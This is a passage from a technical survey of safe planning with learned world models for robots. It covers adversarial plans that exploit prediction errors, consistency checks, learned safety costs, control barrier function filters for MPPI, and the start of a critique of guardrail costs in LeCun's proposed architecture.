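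Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and lowered its adversarial rate to 5%. On a subset of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning with the original labels reached only 42% success, so the gain came from the correction rather than the extra training. The Wall result therefore mostly shows how a search behaves when the model has one large, systematic error. A data set without that error could give a much lower adversarial rate.

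### The round-trip check

The repair that Tian and colleagues propose leaves the world model unchanged. They train a small network $g$ to look at two consecutive states and estimate which actions connect them. For each candidate plan, the network reads the actions back from the predicted states, and the planner compares them with the actions it actually planned:

$$r=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\bigr\|^2$$

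Here $\hat z_t$ is a predicted state, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $H$ is the number of blocks. If a block's actions add up to 8 units but the predicted states look like a move of 5, that block contributes 9 to the sum. The planner adds a weighted $r$ to the predicted cost.

The network estimates only the sum of each block of five actions because many different blocks lead to the same state. On TwoRoom, its estimates were almost perfect, while a network trained to estimate each action separately did no better than guessing the average.

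The check can help even if it doesn't reliably identify adversarial plans, as long as their mismatch tends to be larger than that of good plans competing in the same round. On Wall, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Planning took 0.2% longer on Wall and 3.1% longer on Cube.

Tian and colleagues ran the test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, including a third model, JEPA-WM. The table gives the adversarial rate without the check, and the final plan's success rate without and with the check. For MPPI, the adversarial rates are for the averaged plan and the success rates are for a sampled one.

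| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate (%) | Success without / with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68 | 24 / 55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52 | 39 / 76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47 | 37 / 41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32 | 56 / 94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17 | 62 / 72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16 | 64 / 79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14 | 71 / 75 |
| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8 | 82 / 81 |
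| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7 | 77 / 81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7 | 86 / 80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6 | 67 / 52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0 | 92 / 88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0 | 100 / 92 |

The rate of adversarial plans ranges from 0% to 68% across settings. In the last six rows, the check brought no significant gain and success often fell, so Tian and colleagues recommend leaving those planners unchanged. On Reacher, where torques move a two-joint arm, the gain was small even though the adversarial rate was high. The effects of torques within a block do not simply add up, so their sum is a poor summary there.

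Other remedies were less effective on Wall. Tripling the number of samples brought CEM to 45%, and stopping at the best round brought it to 56%. Penalizing plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed brought it to 61%. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all five predictors share, and they would probably share errors if they learned from the same faulty positions.

Replanning also hides much of the problem. The standard evaluation on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then lets the agent plan again. CEM solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by its second. With the check, it solved 66% and 89%. But on Cube, CEM solved 70% even with replanning, and the check raised this to 81%.

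### What missed goals imply for safety

The round-trip study measured missed goals. None of its tasks had a guardrail cost, so the rates in the table don't measure how often safety constraints were broken.

The same mechanism should apply to a guardrail cost computed from predicted states. The planner minimizes this cost as part of its total, so a plan can score well on it because the model mispredicts where the robot will go. How often that leads to a violation is harder to infer. Getting closer to the goal image always lowers the task cost, while a guardrail cost usually stops falling once the predicted violation reaches zero. Beyond that point, further prediction errors do not lower the guardrail cost, although the task cost still favours any shortcuts that the guardrail wrongly accepts. On the other hand, a safety constraint has to hold at every step, while the goal test concerns only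 where a plan ends. Replanning also cannot undo a collision, although it can recover from a missed goal.

A little direct evidence comes from Push-T, where TierCEM hit the obstacle more often with DINO-WM than with exact states. However, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues did not test whether adversarial plans caused the increase.

### Following the model's gradients

A neural network also provides gradients, so a planner can improve a plan by gradient descent instead of drawing samples. This takes far fewer model evaluations, but it can lead the plan more directly to where the model is wrong. The gradient indicates how to change every action at once to lower the predicted cost, whether or not the true cost falls.

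Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, track the difference between the two costs during a search:

$$\Delta=L_{\text{env}}-L_{\text{model}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the predicted distance to the goal, and $L_{\text{env}}$ is the distance after the simulator executes the plan. On 50 PointMaze problems with DINO-WM, gradient descent lowered $L_{\text{model}}$ but not $L_{\text{env}}$, so the gap $\Delta$ grew. CEM had almost no gap. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM on PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that CEM's apparent robustness does not extend to every task.

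Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the model. Online world modelling plans with the current model, executes the plan in a simulator and adds the true outcome to the training data. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It changes the recorded states and actions slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the network $f_\theta$ to predict correctly anyway:

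$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\bigl\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

The changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ have to stay below a set size. The table shows success rates in percent with replanning.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
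| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial training, gradient planning matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Training on the outcomes of the planner's own plans did not help on Push-T or Wall, which surprised Agrawal and colleagues. They argue that more data alone will not fix gradient planning. Adversarial training made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, removed many local optima and narrowed the gap on PointMaze. Smoothing also makes the search easier, so it is unclear from the success rates how much of the gain came from fewer adversarial plans.

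Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme form of the problem in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. Their planner, GRASP, optimizes a plan's intermediate states along with its actions and penalizes any gap between a chosen state and the model's prediction. Many trajectory optimizers do the same with physical models to avoid differentiating through a long chain of predictions. When the model was a neural network, the optimizer could find a tiny change to almost any state, even one far from the goal, that made the model predict reaching the goal in a single step with no action.

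GRASP therefore ignores the slopes with respect to the states that enter the model, and follows only those with respect to the actions. If $\bar s_t$ is a state that the optimizer treats as fixed in that term, it minimizes

$$\sum_t\bigl\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\bigr\|^2+\gamma\sum_t\bigl\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{\text{goal}}\bigr\|^2$$

The second sum pulls each predicted state toward the goal. Random noise on the states helps the search get around barriers. Psenka and colleagues prove that a differentiable objective that doesn't use the state slopes at all cannot have only plans consistent with the model as its minima. GRASP therefore occasionally switches to ordinary gradient descent through the whole plan.

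On Push-T with a 40-step horizon, blocking the state slopes raised GRASP's success rate from 46.6% to 59.0%. CEM reached 61.4% at that horizon, but at 80 steps it fell to 2.8%, compared with 10.4% for GRASP. Psenka and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal in the learned model's prediction. An adversarial plan would therefore count as a success, so these figures don't measure how well GRASP avoids such plans in the real task.

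LeCun, who promotes guardrail costs as a safety mechanism, is a co-author of both papers.

### Learning a safety cost from past violations

None of these gradient planners had a safety constraint. A second line of work gives sampling planners a safety cost that is also learned from data, usually in simulated tasks where a robot drives to a goal among hazards. Such a planner can go wrong because the model mispredicts the next state or because the learned cost is wrong for that state.

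*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that is given neither the robot's dynamics nor the rule that defines a violation. Four or five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, predict the next state, and a classifier predicts whether that state breaks the constraint. Violations are rare in the data, so a classifier could have high accuracy while labeling every state safe. Liu and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training.

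The planner then assumes the worst prediction at each step. If $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that network $b$ predicts, the cost of a plan is

$$\sum_t \beta^t\max_b\,c(s^b_{t+1})$$

where $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ reduces the weight of later steps. One network that predicts a violation is enough to mark the plan unsafe. The planner then selects its elites much as constrained CEM does.

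In the first 10,000 training steps on the easier of two tasks with a point-shaped robot, this planner violated the constraint 16 times on average, compared with 184 for CEM with a large penalty. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, this planner violated it 231 times, or in 2.3% of steps, and CEM did so 746 times. Both planners used the same models and classifier, so the difference comes from how they handled the cost.

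Networks trained on overlapping data can all be wrong about the same plans because their errors are not independent. If the errors were independent and five networks each missed an unsafe plan 10% of the time, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a charge for uncertainty, so that the planner works with $c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a)$. The term $u$ is large where the model has little data or its predictions are uncertain. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a policy that meets the limit on this inflated cost also meets the true limit with probability $1-\delta$, if the charge is based on

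$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4\,|S|\,|A|}{\delta}}$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ was tried in state $s$. The guarantee holds for whatever policy the search returns, even if the search picked that policy because of favourable errors in the model. But with 64 states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, bringing $u$ down to 0.1 takes about 7,900 trials of every action in every state. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that applying the full penalty can leave no feasible policy.

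In practice they use a simpler measure of uncertainty and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode, raising it if the true cost exceeded the limit and lowering it otherwise. The planner therefore becomes more cautious only after a violation. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes exceeded the limit. On a racing task with camera images, where the car must never skid, 93.3 of about 200 episodes exceeded the limit. At the end of training, the car still had an average cost of 0.4 per episode against a limit of zero.

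*LS³* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines a learned violation classifier with a learned version of the terminal set. Every plan must end in a state similar to those from which the robot has completed the task before. The combination addresses dead ends as well as immediate violations, but the classical guarantee of recursive feasibility no longer applies because the terminal set is only a classifier's estimate.

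### Safe scores from robots that barely move

*SafeDreamer* (2023) combines constrained CEM with learned models of reward and cost. Networks called critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the planning horizon, and the planner keeps plans whose predicted cost stays below a fixed limit.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found such fixed limits hard to set because a low limit kept the robot from exploring and learning, while a high one led to many violations. A limit that seems strict for a short plan can also allow many violations over a full episode. For example, if each three-step plan may contain one violation, a 200-step episode can contain about 70.

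The method, SPOWL, also trains a policy that outputs cautious actions directly. The planner predicts the reward and cost of plans drawn from this policy, averages each, and keeps only plans that do at least as well as both averages. The robot executes the planned action if the critics' estimates of its reward and cost are both no worse than those for the policy's action. Otherwise it follows the policy.

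The table gives average reward and average safety cost per episode after 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2 is a world-model planner without a safety cost.

| Task | SPOWL reward / cost | SafeDreamer reward / cost | TD-MPC2 reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Point robot, push | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
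| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, goal 1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Four-legged Doggo, goal 1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| Four-legged Ant, goal 1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL cut the safety cost by at least 94% compared with TD-MPC2, often with a modest loss of reward, but it did not reach zero cost on any task. SafeDreamer reached zero cost on four tasks but earned almost no reward on two of them. It could not start collecting data on the Ant task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and some ended sooner. Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer on position and distance readings, while its best published results used images, so the comparison may understate its ability.

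The low final costs also came after many violations. On the first task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step throughout training, or about 66,000 in total over 5 million steps. These violations are harmless in simulation, but a real robot would need another source of unsafe examples.

SPOWL trains several critics to estimate the safety cost, and one test compared ways of combining their estimates. Taking the lowest estimate made the safety cost too optimistic and led to dangerous violations, because it favours whichever critic underestimates the cost. Taking the highest made the robot too cautious to perform well, and taking the average worked best.

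### Constraints and error bounds in the latent space

Two planners from 2026 treat the learned safety condition as a hard constraint. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a network that estimates the distance to the nearest violation. If $h$ is this distance minus a safety buffer, every step of a plan must satisfy

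$$h(z_{k+1})\ge 0.95\,h(z_k)$$

A robot 1 m outside the buffer must therefore plan to stay at least 0.95 m from it after one step and 0.60 m after ten. The planner repeatedly solves convex approximations of the problem, as SCvx does. Younger limits how sharply the networks' outputs can bend, which keeps these approximations accurate.

The planner starts from the result of a small MPPI search, and it was much less safe without this start. In the main comparison on two navigation tasks, it had fewer violations than MPPI and CEM planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same time, but the difference was not statistically significant. About a fifth to a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation. In most of these, the planner had found no plan that the model predicted to be safe, and it executed one predicted to be unsafe. Adversarial plans, which the safety network wrongly rates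 as safe, therefore explain at most a minority of the violations.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, try to bound the model's errors using conformal prediction. They compare the model's predictions with recorded transitions held out of training, and choose a bound that covers nearly all of the errors. For a failure probability of 10% over a 20-step plan, each step may fail with probability 0.5%, which requires at least 199 recorded transitions. The planner then requires every state within the error bounds to be safe, not just the predicted one.

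Nath and colleagues use a learned classifier to determine what counts as safe, and set its threshold so that only a chosen share of images showing a violation would pass. A share of 2% gives the detector from the example above, but here the whole range of states must pass, which makes a miss less likely. The researchers report that their method was safer than the planners they compared it with, in tasks that included a height limit for a cube and an angle limit for a robot arm's joint.

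The probability guarantee assumes that errors during execution are statistically interchangeable with those in the recorded data. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by recording varied, randomized runs and keeping plans within the region the data cover. But a search that favours underestimated costs does not choose plans at random, so the errors along its chosen plan may be larger than those in the recordings. On Wall, adversarial plans had predicted end states close to the training data, so staying within the covered region may not exclude them. Collecting the recordings by running the planner itself, and repeating this whenever the planner changes, would meet the assumption more closely.

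## Filters that check the planner's output

A robot can use an unreliable planner if a safety filter checks each action before the motors carry it out. The filter changes an action only if it would lead from the current state to an unsafe one. The same filter works whether the planner's error comes from a bad local optimum, an unfinished solve or an unsafe average of two safe plans. In the DualGuard tests, a filter of this kind eliminated the collisions of a planner that otherwise hit an obstacle in at least half of its runs, though many of the filtered runs timed out.

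### A filter for the car that braked too late

Many filters rely on a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The barrier function $h(x)$ is positive in states from which the robot can stay safe, zero at the edge of that region and negative outside it. Suppose the state changes at the rate $f(x)+B(x)u$. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has an action $u$ with

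$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+B(x)\,u\bigr)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this linear form. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha>0$ sets how fast it may fall. The satellite controller by Olucak and colleagues limits the approach to the edge in the same way. If the condition always holds, then $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts inside the region never leaves it, which control engineers call forward invariance.

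The car from the first section travels at 20 m/s, brakes at up to 5 m/s² and collides because it plans only one second ahead. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so with a wall at distance $d$ a natural barrier is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{10}$$

If $u$ is the car's acceleration, $h$ changes at the rate $-v-vu/5$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$u\le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

Take $\alpha=1$ per second. At 45 m from the wall, $h$ is 5 and the limit is $-3.75$ m/s². The planner, which cannot yet see the wall, proposes to hold speed. The filter looks for the allowed action closest to that proposal:

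$$\min_u\;(u-0)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\le-3.75,\quad u\ge-5$$

The answer is $-3.75$. If the planner had already proposed braking at 4 m/s², the filter would not have changed the action. At 60 m the limit is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 40 m the limit is $-5$, which is full braking. While $h$ is at least zero, the filter never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, so the car cannot reach the dead end.

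A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but it is outside the region that this barrier protects. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) states more generally that there is usually no controller that can keep a robot inside the whole set of states that satisfy the constraints, so designers protect a smaller set.

### Why checking is easier than planning

The filter chooses only the current action, whereas the planner chooses every action and state over its horizon. Because the current state is known, $\nabla h$, $f$ and $B$ are fixed. The barrier condition is then linear in $u$ for control-affine dynamics, in which the action enters the rate of change linearly, as it does above. If the limits on the action are also linear, the filter's problem is a small convex quadratic program, so a local search is enough to solve it.

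With a single control input, the filter only has to clip that input to an interval. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this remains true with any number of barriers. Each barrier sets a lower or an upper bound on the input, and the tightest bounds define the interval.

The filter's problem is convex even for the disc from the first section. Suppose the vehicle commands its velocity directly and $h$ is its distance from the disc's edge. With $\alpha=1$, a vehicle 1 m from the edge may approach the disc at no more than 1 m/s, but it may move sideways at any speed. The allowed velocities all lie on one side of a straight line, so the filter does not have to choose between left and right, and it does not look for a way around the disc.

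The difficult work goes into finding $h$ before the robot starts. For the car, a formula for the stopping distance was enough, while DualGuard needs heavy computation in advance. A common shortcut starts from the distance $d$ and its rate of change, $-v$, and uses

$$b=a\,d-v$$

as the barrier, so that the speed may be at most $a$ times the distance. With $a=1$ per second, this permits 20 m/s at a distance of 20 m, where the car can no longer stop. With $a=0.25$, the brakes can always satisfy the condition at speeds up to 20 m/s, but at that speed the car has to stay 80 m away, twice its stopping distance. *BR-MPPI* notes that engineers often use such candidate barriers without a guarantee that a suitable action exists in every safe state.

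### The check as a cost or a repair

Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, first put the barrier condition into MPPI's objective. Each step of a sampled plan adds

$$C\,\max\bigl(0,\;(1-\beta)\,h(x_{k-1})-h(x_k)\bigr)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the planner penalizes a sample whenever $h$ falls by more than 10% in one step, which can happen long before the sample reaches an obstacle. But the task terms in the objective can still outweigh this penalty.

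Shield-MPPI therefore adjusts the first few actions after MPPI has averaged its samples, using gradient steps to reduce the remaining violation of the barrier condition. There is no time to run these steps to convergence, so the controller takes a fixed number, which Yin and colleagues describe as "an effective heuristic". Their invariance proof applies only if the adjusted actions satisfy the condition, and a few local steps cannot ensure that. The barrier in their tests also depends only on the car's distance from the centre of the track, so it can be positive when the car is already going too fast for the next corner.

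In simulated laps with random disturbances and a deliberately poor task cost, plain MPPI had a crash rate of 46% and Shield-MPPI 2%. A hypothetical version of MPPI that cancelled every disturbance still had a crash rate of 31%, so the poor task cost caused many of the crashes. Shield-MPPI's repair helped most with few samples and short horizons. On a real one-fifth-scale car limited to 20 samples, Shield-MPPI averaged 4.6 m/s without a collision, compared with 2.6 m/s for plain MPPI.

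Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, use only a cost, without a barrier function, and make it stricter when the model predicts badly. The controller compares each predicted state with the measured one. As the error grows, it enlarges the obstacles, raises the penalty and narrows the sampling. It also raises the temperature, so that the average depends less on cost differences that may be wrong. In 50 simulated runs with a slow actuator that the planner's model left out, the average number of violating steps per run fell from 4.16 to 0.62. For a two-joint arm it fell from 3.08 to 0.10. The paper's theorem bounds the probability that a plan's last state is unsafe, but does not rule out violations. It assumes that the model error does not grow over the horizon.

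### A filter inside every sample

A filter that acts only on the final action does not stop the planner from proposing unsafe ones, which contributed to the timeouts in the DualGuard tests. *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024) addresses this with GS-MPPI, a method that filters each random action in every simulated sample before the model predicts the next state. The planner therefore compares motions the robot would make with the filter on, and no samples are wasted on collisions. The controller filters the chosen action again when executing it.

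The filter has to be fast because the controller evaluates it 200,000 times per second when it makes ten plans per second, each with 1,000 samples of 20 steps. Rabiee and Hoagg merge all the barriers into one smooth function, which reduces the filter to a single constraint with an explicit formula for its output. Their theorem guarantees safety if the model is exact, the merged barrier meets certain conditions and the motors can deliver any action the formula produces. They demonstrated the method with a simulated ground robot that reached a different goal among six obstacles in each of four runs, which are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

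### A smoothed barrier can close an open gap

With several obstacles, the barrier that matters is the smallest one. The minimum of several functions has kinks where two of them are equal, so GS-MPPI uses a smooth approximation called the soft minimum:

$$h_\rho=-\frac1\rho\ln\sum_j e^{-\rho h_j}$$

The soft minimum always lies below the true minimum, but this safety margin can be too large. If two barriers have values of 0.6 and 5 and $\rho=1$, the soft minimum is only about 0.01 too low. If both are 0.6, it is too low by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which makes it negative even though both barriers are positive. In general, $k$ equal barriers lower it by $(\ln k)/\rho$.

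The middle of a gap between two obstacles is a place where two barriers are equal. Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, analyse two discs of radius $r$ with a gap of width $2w$ between them, for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. They build each barrier from the squared distance to the disc's centre and its rate of change, much like $b$ above. The true minimum is largest at the centre of the gap, where it equals

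$$m=a\,w\,(2r+w)$$

This is positive for any open gap, but the soft minimum is positive there only if $\rho m>\ln 2$. One of their gaps has $w=0.12$ and $m=0.606$. At $\rho=1$ the soft minimum is $-0.087$, so the filter treats the gap as closed. At $\rho=2$ it is 0.26, and the gap is open.

Drawing more samples cannot get the planner through the gap, because the filter keeps every sample inside the region where the soft minimum is at least zero, and with $\rho=1$ that region ends before the gap. More samples would only explore the space in front of the gap more thoroughly. This differs from an ordinary shortage of samples, where a safe plan is rare but can still be drawn. If the best safe route leads through the gap, the planner has to take a worse route or stop.

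Exact-Safe MPPI works with the true minimum. Its filter finds every barrier whose value lies within a small tolerance $\delta$ of the smallest and enforces the conditions for all of them at once:

$$\min_{u,\,\mu}\;\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\mu\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_j(x,u)+\alpha(h_j)+\mu_j h_j\ge 0$$

Here $v$ is the sampled or planned action and $\dot h_j(x,u)$ is the rate at which barrier $j$ changes. The slack $\mu_j$ lets the robot approach an obstacle faster, at a penalty. Because the filter multiplies it by $h_j$, the slack has no effect at the edge of the safe set, where $h_j = 0$.

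The safety proof relies on this property. When a barrier reaches zero inside the protected set, it is the smallest barrier, so the filter enforces it. Its slack term is zero there, so the full condition applies and the barrier cannot become negative. Coker and Cui conclude that a robot that starts in the protected set stays in it. They assume that the quadratic program has a solution everywhere in and near that set, that the actions and slacks stay bounded, and that the filter acts continuously on a system that follows the model. The program does not include motor limits.

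Their main experiment simulated a vehicle that had to pass between two obstacles, either discs or squares with rounded corners. They did 4,400 runs with the soft minimum and 550 with the exact one, over a range of gap widths and eight values of $\rho$. The table groups the soft-minimum runs by $\rho m$.

| $\rho m$ | Runs | Passed the gap (%) | Deadlocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $\ln 2$ (0.69) | 1,050 | 0 | 99.6 |
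| $\ln 2$ to 1 | 350 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| 1 or more | 3,000 | 100 | 0 |

No run passed through a gap that was closed according to the theory. The 50 deadlocks in the middle row match a single setting just above the threshold, where the gap was open but so narrow that the planner never sampled a way through. Neither filter led to a safety violation in any of the 4,950 runs. When the smoothed filter closes a gap, the robot stops in front of it without colliding.

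A very large $\rho$ would make the soft minimum almost exact, but it causes numerical problems. Coker and Cui ran each setting 400 times on a map with nine constraints. The soft minimum produced no violations for $\rho$ up to 50, but it produced 34 at $\rho = 200$ and 53 at $\rho = 1{,}000$. Exact-Safe MPPI produced none. A variant that enforced only the smallest barrier also violated constraints, because when two barriers are equal, satisfying one can violate the other.

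The practical effect of the closed gaps is less clear. Rabiee and Hoagg used $\rho=20$, which lowers the soft minimum by only 0.035 between two obstacles. No goal on the nine-constraint map required a route that smoothing would have closed, and Coker and Cui say their experiments do not show how common such routes are.

### Barrier rates and learned probabilities

Two other designs from 2025 use constraint information inside MPPI but do not guarantee safety. BR-MPPI, which stands for barrier-rate guided MPPI, turns the barrier condition into an equation:

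$$h(x_{t+1})-h(x_t)=-\alpha_t\,h(x_t)$$

The rate $\alpha_t$ can vary from step to step. When it is negative, the robot moves away from the obstacle. The planner samples changes in the rates along with the actions, then adjusts both so that the equation holds approximately for every obstacle. Because $\alpha_t$ can take any value, a sample can satisfy the equation and still be unsafe. A cost term favours negative rates near an obstacle, but some samples still pass through obstacles.

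*BR-MPPI* compared its method with four safety-oriented versions of MPPI, including GS-MPPI, Shield-MPPI and plain MPPI with an output filter. The tests used five simulated robots, with 100 trials for each combination of method and robot. BR-MPPI reached the goal in 87% to 100% of trials, depending on the robot, and was the only method with no unsafe trials on any robot. It has no safety guarantee, but it was safer in these tests than methods that have one, because the tests did not meet the conditions of those guarantees. Some of the barriers required actions beyond the motors' limits. When GS-MPPI's formula gave a correction larger than a motor could deliver, the robot carried out a weaker one, which the theorem does not cover.

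BC-MPPI, by Ezeji and colleagues, replaces the barrier with a neural network that estimates the probability that a sample satisfies the constraints. The planner multiplies each sample's weight by this probability. If one sample has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the first gets 99 times the weight at equal cost, but the two weights are equal if the second sample's cost is lower by about $4.6\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature. If all the samples have the same probability, the probability cancels out, as a fixed penalty would.

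The probability is reliable only if the network is accurate. Ezeji and colleagues trained the network on 70% of 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights. On the remaining flights, it explained about 8% of the variation in constraint violation. The planner still had fewer collisions than standard MPPI in the most complex scenes. Ezeji and colleagues also suggest switching to a simpler, verified controller when the probability drops too low.

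### Conditions that the guarantee needs

*The filter works only if some action satisfies all its conditions.* Mousavi and colleagues give an example with five barriers, in which a vehicle at position 2 has a velocity of $-2.8$. The vehicle satisfies every safety condition, but one barrier requires an acceleration of at least 2.6 and the motor can deliver only 2. The filter therefore has no solution, and the vehicle needs a fallback, such as the rest of an earlier safe plan. Choosing different gains (the numbers in the role of $a$ and $\alpha$ above) removed this state from the protected set. A linear program then proved that the filter has a solution everywhere in the smaller set. This test covers linear models and constraints with flat sides. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for nonlinear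 models.

*The filter needs to act often enough.* The proofs assume that it updates the action continuously, but a computer holds each action until the next update. With $\alpha=2$, the filter lets the car keep driving at 20 m/s when it is 50 m from the wall. If the filter next acts 0.6 seconds later, the car is 38 m away and needs 40 m to stop. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the errors between updates are small enough, the robot stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) tightens the barrier condition by a margin that covers the change between updates, which keeps the robot in the original set but makes it more cautious. The simulated samples inside GS-MPPI and Exact-Safe MPPI also move in discrete steps, so they can leave the protected set slightly even when the theorem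 holds for continuous motion.

*The barrier has to be valid for the real robot.* On a wet road, the car may brake at only 4 m/s². The filter still allows 20 m/s at 40 m from the wall, and a car that brakes fully from there hits the wall at about 9 m/s. A filter therefore does not protect against model errors that its barrier shares with the planner. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the robot stays only within a relaxed version of the protected set. Distance errors have a similar effect. When BR-MPPI used a neural network's distance estimates instead of exact distances, one of three robots went from no collisions to 11 in 100 trials, although planning took half as long.

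Even when all these conditions hold, a filtered robot may never reach its goal. If a planner always proposes driving straight at a target behind an obstacle, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle when the robot reaches its edge. If the obstacle is a disc and the robot is slightly off centre, the remaining sideways motion carries it around. In front of a long flat wall, the sideways motion leads back toward the point nearest the target, and the robot stays there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) derives conditions under which this happens in controllers that combine a barrier with a function that pulls the robot toward its goal. It can happen with a linear model and a single convex obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterizes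 two other outcomes, in which filtered systems circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

Running the filter inside every sample makes this less likely, because samples that drive at the wall then make no progress and the planner can choose one that goes around. The planner still has to draw such a sample, and the wall may be longer than any path within its horizon.

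## Does a built-in guardrail cost guarantee that it is obeyed?

A safety filter checks the planner from outside. Yann LeCun proposes putting the safety conditions in the planner's own objective instead, and has said that an agent built this way must obey them. His design is a form of MPC with a learned world model, so it can fail in the same ways as the planners described so far.

### The design and the claim

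LeCun set out the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI, his employer at the time, previewed it in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts where a sequence of actions leads, a cost module turns each state into a single number, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A fifth module stores past states, and a sixth sets up the others for each task.

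The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which covers immediate harms such as damage to the agent or a broken rule of behaviour, and training cannot change it. The critic is a trained network that estimates the intrinsic cost of later states. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) compare the whole cycle to MPC and say the key difference is that the model is learned.

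In slides for a talk in July 2023, LeCun calls the fixed safety terms guardrail objectives and applies them to every predicted state. His diagrams amount to minimizing

$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_N)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}G_k(\hat s_i)$$

where $\hat s_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps and $G_k$ is one of the guardrail costs. The search can use gradients, graph search or other standard methods. A version for chatbots plans a list of numbers that represents the answer, with guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style, and a language model then turns the numbers into text. The slide on this version states that minimizing the costs "gives guarantees".

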